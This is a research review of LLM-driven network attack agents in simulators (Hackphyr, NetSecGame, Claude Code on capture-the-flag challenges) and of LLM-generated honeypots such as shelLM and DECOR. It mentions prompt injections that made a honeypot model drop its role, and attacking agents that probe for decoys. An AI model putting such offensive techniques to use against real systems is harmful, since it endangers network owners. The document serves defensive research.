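GPT-4 cost thirty times as much as GPT-3.5, and OpenAI could change it at any time, which made experiments hard to reproduce. A company using it to test its own defences would also have to send details of its network to an outside provider. In *Hackphyr*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) therefore trained a small model that runs on the user's own hardware.

The researchers started from Zephyr-7b-β, an open model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on a single graphics card. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples for a particular task. Their method, QLoRA, saves memory by compressing the original weights and training only a small set of additional ones. They used 1,641 questions and answers. Roughly 1,080 tested whether the model understood the state of the game and its rules, and 450 taught it to write valid actions.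 Stronger models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Anthropic's Claude) wrote both sets as if teaching a student, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The last 113 taught good decisions, using only moves that had led to a discovery in GPT-4's own games in the small scenario.

They tested Hackphyr over 150 episodes of up to 100 steps. They also added a scenario with three internal networks, in which the attacker has to take over one server network to reach the other. This scenario takes at least eight steps. Each cell below gives the win rate without the defender, then with it.

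| Agent | Small | Full | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% / 83% | 100% / 53% | 82% / 36% |
| Hackphyr | 94% / 60% | 89% / 44% | 50% / 23% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% / 20% | 30% / 17% | 10% / 7% |
| Zephyr before fine-tuning | 30% / 3% | 24% / 3% | 2% / 1% |
| Q-learning | 67% / 78% | 59% / 71% | 0% / 0% |
| Random | 41% / 4% | 31% / 3% | 5% / below 1% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved Zephyr's performance. Without it, Zephyr did worse than the random agent in all three undefended scenarios, largely because nearly half of its moves were invalid and the random agent makes only valid ones. Hackphyr, the fine-tuned version, came second among the language models in every scenario, ahead of the much larger GPT-3.5-turbo.

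When *Expert Systems with Applications* published the work in October 2025, Stratosphere's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (2025) emphasised the 94% and described the model's performance as close to GPT-4's. That figure comes from the scenario that supplied the 113 good moves and that the researchers used to choose the training settings. The three-network scenario is a better test of what the model learned, and Hackphyr won 50% there, compared with 82% for GPT-4. That is still respectable for a model of this size, given that Q-learning never won there.

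The researchers retrained the model with one part of the data left out at a time to find out which examples mattered. Without the 113 good moves, it won none of its 150 games in the full scenario, even though it made far fewer invalid moves than plain Zephyr. Without the 450 examples of valid actions, it won 85% of games without a defender and 50% with one, close to the complete model's 89% and 44%. Training on the rules therefore did little to help the model win unless it was also trained on a capable player's moves.

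Hackphyr typically fails by repeating the same kind of action. When it can't find a way forward, it tends to keep looking for services, and in many lost games it never reaches the next stage. Stratosphere compares this to a person sticking with a safe choice, and proposes better memory as the remedy.

### The same network with new addresses

In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) examined the problem that had forced the group to keep the addresses fixed for Q-learning. Their collaborators included Garcia, Rigaki, Catania and researchers at the University of Texas at El Paso. They used the same company network with six sets of addresses. The agents that needed training trained on five sets, and all agents were tested on the sixth, without a defender.

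A ReAct agent using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with no training on the game, won 250 of 263 games (95%). The random agent won 6%, compared with 31% of full-scenario games in 2023 under the same 100-step limit, so the newer version of the game, which includes a firewall between the office computers and the servers, seems considerably harder. An organisation can run gpt-oss-120b on its own machines, so the model offers the privacy that Hackphyr was meant to provide. It needs no fine-tuning, but it does need much stronger hardware.

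Most of the trained agents failed on the new addresses. Two deep Q-learning agents won 2% to 3% of their games, and a third, which used a language model to turn the state into numbers, won none. The best trained agent replaced each address with a description of the machine's role, such as a host with a certain service open. It won 66% after 331,000 training episodes. Another agent, which practised on the new network before the test, won 40%.

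Lukáš and colleagues conclude that agents tied to specific addresses fail when the addresses change. The role-based agent's results support this, but those of the deep Q-learning agents are muddled. Two of them received no addresses, only twelve general features such as the number of services on a host, yet their win rates fell from between 25% and 35% on a familiar network to almost nothing on the new one, so memorised addresses can't fully explain the drop. The paper reports the third agent's win rate on the training networks as 100% in one place and zero in another, so it is unclear whether that agent ever won on them.

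The ReAct agent's thirteen losses looked much like Hackphyr's. In twelve of them it got stuck proposing invalid actions until it used up its allowance. It is also the most expensive type of agent to run, because it calls a large model for every decision. Its reasoning is hard to inspect.

### From the game to real systems

In all these experiments, the designers decided what an action could do. In the Hackphyr paper, every action has a success probability of 1.0, so once the agent has found a service and chosen to exploit it, it gains control of the machine. It doesn't have to find a weakness, write a program or interpret a confusing error message, and the game gives it a clear summary of its discoveries. A win is therefore evidence that a model can put steps in a sensible order and adapt them to what it finds, but not that it could break into a real computer. The group did not intend to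 try this on anyone, and Rigaki writes that all the experiments against networks took place in simulators.

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a paper on small attacking models, makes the same objection to Hackphyr. Real commands fail in ways that a simulator leaves out, for instance because a program lacks an option or stops to prompt for input. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes a test in which Happe and colleagues had language models attack a realistic Windows company network. The models had enough knowledge to attack without help, but their results varied from run to run.

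By 2026, carrying out an attack was much less of an obstacle. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research institute RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. People given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 had almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it no meaningful expert guidance and stepped in only when a process hung.

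These agents had to carry out steps that are assumed in NetSecGame, so the group's early finding that language models could plan an intrusion holds up well. The detailed win rates matter less now because they come from GPT-4 and smaller models. NetSecGame remains useful because it can include an opponent. The RAND challenges involved passive targets, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

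NetSecGame has had a simple defender since 2023. Defending agents can now also learn to monitor traffic, spot anomalies and block attackers, according to Stratosphere's *NetSecGame*, which announced version 0.1.0 in January 2026. The version in the 2026 study has a blocking action for defenders, and its scoring includes a penalty for false positives, which the 2023 game lacked. Version 0.2.0 followed in April with a more robust server and tighter control over each episode, so that researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, according to Stratosphere's *Reinforcement Learning*. But Lukáš and colleagues left blocking switched off, so their agent's 95% doesn't show how it would do against a defender that learns.

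## Language models as defensive decoys, and the research agenda in 2026

Besides NetSecGame, in which a defender can block an attacker, Garcia has worked since 2023 on misleading attackers with decoys that a language model generates on the fly. A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts intruders so that defenders can detect, delay and study them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to one, so a login is a much clearer warning than an odd pattern of network flows. This is a considerable advantage for Garcia's group, whose detectors had always struggled with false alarms.

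Honeypots differ in how much they let an intruder do. *HydraPoT* (Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a low-interaction honeypot gives a few fixed replies, while a high-interaction one is a working system, which is more convincing but riskier to run. Cowrie, a widely used program, lies in between. It imitates a Linux shell, the command line through which people control a computer remotely, but follows prewritten rules and settings.

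Those fixed answers reveal that the system is a honeypot. In *LLM in the Shell*, Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2023) argue that such honeypots allow too few actions, contain generic files and look too simple to be real. A person who types an unusual command soon becomes suspicious. Bots rarely detect the deception, and most attacks from the internet are automated, so honeypots collect plenty of data on bots but little on people.

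### How shelLM invents a computer

Muris Sladić, now a doctoral student at CTU, worked on the problem in his master's thesis. With Valeros, Catania and Garcia he built shelLM, a honeypot in which a language model writes the output of every command. A second *SoK* review (2025), on honeypots and language models, dates the general idea to late 2022 and credits Sladić and colleagues with the first implementation.

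When an attacker types a command, shelLM combines its standing instructions, the session's earlier commands and outputs, and the new command into a prompt for GPT-3.5. The model writes what a Linux machine might print, and shelLM displays that text and adds it to the history.

Suppose the attacker lists a folder and the model invents a file called invoices.txt. The name is now in the history, so when the attacker opens the file, the model can write contents to match. The file system exists only as a transcript that the model continues. No command runs, so an attacker can't use the invented machine to break into a real one.

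shelLM's instructions tell the model to be precise and realistic, to reason step by step and never to reveal what it is. shelLM also saves each session under the attacker's address and username, so files the attacker creates are still there the next day, which is unusual for a honeypot.

This memory is expensive. The model retains nothing between calls, so shelLM has to send the whole history again with every command. Models count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the instructions take p tokens and each command with its answer adds t tokens on average, n commands need roughly this much input:

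input ≈ n × p + t × n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of commands, so long sessions cost disproportionately more. One tester's session contained 14,365 tokens, but its input charge of $0.63 corresponds to about 211,000 tokens. The average cost was about $0.80 an hour. Sladić and colleagues consider that affordable inside a private network, where few attackers should turn up, but they recommend a spending limit because an attacker could deliberately run up the bill.

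GPT-3.5 could also process only 16,000 tokens at once. When the history reached that limit, shelLM deleted it, along with every file the model had generated. Answers became less coherent even before that, because models tend to miss information in the middle of a long text. Some system files in the tests contradicted each other. Answers were slow to arrive, which might make an attacker suspicious, although some household devices are slow too.

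HydraPoT, by Saengtong and colleagues, reduces these costs by using a model only where it is needed. It rates each command by how much it changes the system, then sends it to Cowrie, to a small local model or to a large cloud model, according to the owner's rules. It keeps a separate record of the current folder, files, users, software, security settings and services. In a case study, HydraPoT reduced the tokens sent to the cloud by 72.6% and the cost by a factor of 3.7.

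They tested the record with 29 pairs of commands. Different programs handled the two commands in each pair, and the second answer depended on the first. Without the record, 15% to 79% of the second answers were consistent, depending on which programs took part, but with it all of them were. An explicit record therefore seems a better way to give a decoy memory than an ever longer transcript.

### What the first testers noticed

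Twelve security researchers tried shelLM in 2023. They knew it was a honeypot, and their task was to say for each answer whether it helped to give the system away. Three Linux experts then judged the same answers. The 226 results break down as follows:

| | Experts found the answer realistic | Experts found it faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 167 | 1 |
| Participant flagged it | 17 | 41 |

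Sladić and colleagues report a "true negative rate" of 0.90, which they say means that answers were consistent with a real shell 90% of the time. But that rate is 167 divided by 184, so it excludes every answer the experts found faulty. Participants accepted 168 of all 226 answers, or 74%.

The participants also caught 41 of the 42 faulty answers. For example, the command "w", which lists the users logged in, produced a syntax error. Across the twelve sessions, each participant saw three or four errors on average, and a careful intruder may need only one to recognise the decoy. The warning probably caused some of the 17 mistaken flags. One participant thought a folder held too few files, although many small systems have no more.

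Everyone in the study already knew the system was a honeypot, so Saengtong and colleagues are wrong to summarise the study as showing that most users could not reliably identify the honeypot.

### VelLMes and 89 attackers

The next study, *VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025), tested deception directly. It presents a set of four decoys, named after the Slavic god Veles: shelLM, a MySQL database that appears to belong to an IT company, a POP3 mailbox full of invented messages, and a web server that imitates a printer. The shell now ran on a version of GPT-3.5 that the group had fine-tuned, which allowed much shorter instructions.

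They first ran short automatic tests on the models, checking for expected text, a plausible length and consistency between answers. Each cell gives the number of tests passed when all ran in one session, then the number passed when each ran in its own session.

| Decoy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux shell, 12 tests | 7 / 7 | 12 / 10 | 11 / 12 |
| MySQL, 10 tests | 10 / 7 | 10 / 8 | not tested |
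| POP3, 10 tests | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 | not tested |
| HTTP, 10 tests | 7 / 5 | 9 / 4 | not tested |

Most of plain GPT-3.5's failures on the shell came from prompt injections, in which a user types text meant to make the model drop its role. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the failures. The mailbox results show that the larger model was not always better at playing its role.

In the main experiment, 89 people in a university security class, some of them online students from other countries, tried to steal the secret key of a cryptocurrency wallet without being detected. A web page randomly connected each of them to shelLM or a real Ubuntu system. They knew they might be in a honeypot, but not that a language model might be running it. Afterwards, the page hid the terminal and asked what they thought they had attacked.

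| Actual system | Judged a honeypot | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Real Ubuntu | 30 | 16 (35%) |
| shelLM | 30 | 13 (30%) |

ShelLM deceived 30% of its attackers. That figure means little on its own, because only 35% of the people on the real system believed it was real. Overall, 46 of the 89 participants (52%) judged correctly, about the same as chance. The class as a whole could hardly tell the decoy from the real system, largely because it distrusted both. Some took the real Ubuntu system for a trap because the task was too easy or the file names were so tempting.

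Sladić and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They suspect that without it about half the attackers would have judged their system real, more of them on Ubuntu than on shelLM, because some of shelLM's answers were plainly wrong. The groups are too small to test this guess, and the true gap between the two systems could easily be 20 percentage points. The experiment is still much better than the 2023 one because it compared shelLM with a real system.

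The group then put ten copies of shelLM on the internet for five days in February 2025. Of 2,825 sessions, 151 were interactive enough to analyse. Sladić and colleagues report correct output for 98.91% of 276 commands, but their counts for each kind of attack show that all 276 came from automated sessions. The only human attacker typed seven more commands, and shelLM answered six correctly. shelLM evidently copes well with bots, which are easier to fool than people.

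### When the attacker is also a model

Intruders may now be language models too. The laboratory tested a language-model decoy against ARACNE, an agent that plans an attack and enters the commands itself. Tomas Nieponice built ARACNE during a three-week internship under Garcia and Valeros (Nieponice, 2025, *Introducing ARACNE, a new LLM-based shell pentesting agent*).

Nieponice, Valeros and Garcia (2025) gave the ARACNE agent ten goals on shelLM and ran it once with its full history and once with a summarised one. It reached six goals each time, though not the same six. One goal was to find out whether the system was a honeypot, which ARACNE managed in only one run. The researchers consider the sample too small to say which version is better.

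The scores also need careful interpretation, because reaching a goal counted as a win for ARACNE. Several of those wins would count as successes for the decoy too, since an agent that copies a fake wallet gains nothing and leaves the defenders a record of its methods.

Independent tests suggest that deception works on such attackers, at least when they aren't looking for it. In *Perry* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs on a network without decoys and in none of the 30 runs with them. Two thefts are too few to establish that the decoys prevented any, but the agent also sent about 90% of its commands to decoys, which is stronger evidence that the deception worked.

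More recent models are not noticeably better at avoiding decoys. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a study by the security company Horizon3.ai that tested bait such as a planted file of passwords. People fell for it about 37% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the 21 models tested. A model that had identified the trap in its reasoning usually attacked it anyway. Planted bait is simpler than a shell that has to answer any command, so the study doesn't show that shelLM would fool a model for long.

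An attacker can also look for decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) presents a testing agent that does so, and calls deception's record against autonomous agents "far less clear" than its record against people. The evidence so far supports using deception to waste an unsuspecting attacker's effort, but there is much less reason to rely on it against an attacker that checks for decoys first.

### From decoys to a product

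Melisseus, a project with Garcia as its contact, aims to build honeypots on open models that run locally. This would avoid cloud charges and keep the attacker's session on the defender's own machines. The project's page on the European Next Generation Internet (NGI) initiative's site lists seven protocols to imitate, including SSH, HTTP and two for databases, and describes the project as an early research demo.

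DECOR is closer to the market. Sladić and Garcia designed it to defend against intruders who log in to a company network with stolen credentials and so raise no alarm. It redirects them to cloud decoys placed along the company's normal access routes. According to Czech Technical University's *AI deception project takes top prize at CTU*, the team says a company can set it up in under 30 minutes, without installing anything or giving access to customer data. The project won the university's start-up programme in 2026.

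Sladić said in Czech Technical University's announcement, *CTU FEE PhD Student Succeeds with AI-Based Protection Against Attackers*, that the technology already works and that the team has tested it in the laboratory and in limited real-world settings. He thinks gaining customers' trust is the harder task. At the end of June 2026, the team was still finishing a first version and expected pilots within months. The announcement includes no figures for how many intruders DECOR has caught or how long it held them.

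Garcia said there that keeping an attacker busy for two or three hours can decide whether a company suffers a major data breach. (A newspaper report that Czech Technical University (2026) republished credits this remark to both men.) He also said that AI is "dramatically increasing the capabilities of both defenders and attackers", and that human teams alone can no longer react quickly enough, so AI has to be part of the defence.

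The point about speed is persuasive, given that Claude Code needed less than an hour for each of the RAND challenges. It supports automating defence, but it doesn't show that automated defence will keep up. The same speed also complicates the case for using decoys to delay attackers. A delay of two or three hours matters a great deal against one human attacker, but an attacker who runs many agents at once can leave one stuck in a decoy while the others carry on.

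### Borrowing from the immune system

Besides deception, the laboratory's agenda includes a draft study of what network defence can learn from biological immunity. In *Rethinking Cybersecurity Defense*, a post from February 2026, the laboratory criticises earlier attempts for copying isolated mechanisms and ignoring how the immune system coordinates them. The study derives sixteen principles, including detection in many places at once, confirmation by several signals, memory of past threats, and a response that can escalate and stop at the right point.

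Slips already followed some of this, since it adds up evidence from many modules before it blocks anyone. Stratosphere Laboratory's *Immunology-inspired model for Slips* describes a fuller version, Slips Immune. One new module asks a language model to propose text patterns, one at a time, that might match malicious domain names, file names or certificates. The module then tests each pattern against harmless data and discards any that is unsafe or too broad. The body does something similar when it eliminates immune cells that react to its own tissue. Another module, named after the T cell, uses the remaining patterns.

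This is a sensible way to use a model that makes mistakes, because a bad suggestion does little harm if the check catches it. But the check is only as good as the harmless data, and a shortage of varied normal traffic limited both CTU-13 and IoT-23.

The laboratory has also returned to anomaly detection, which Garcia criticised in 2014 because anomalies are often harmless. A detector among its Stratosphere Laboratory news for 2026 uses z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from its average:

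z = (value − average) / standard deviation

The detector keeps learning as a network changes, but it treats suspicious changes separately so that an attacker can't easily train it to accept an attack as normal. It also describes in plain text what changed, with a confidence level, to help a person decide whether the anomaly is malicious.

In November 2026 the Stratosphere Laboratory's website listed honeypots on four continents, infrastructure for testing AI agents, and public datasets. The group sells short research contracts through the university. In *Work With Us*, it offers to attack a customer's AI agents before criminals do, for instance by prompt injection, and to rank the weaknesses in the order they should be fixed. It also offers advice on deception, which in the group's experience fails when decoys are placed where they can't detect anything, or when they work but overwhelm defenders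 with automated noise.

The laboratory will also evaluate other companies' deception products. It has the traffic and experience to do this, but two of its members are preparing to compete, through DECOR, with some of the firms whose products it might test.
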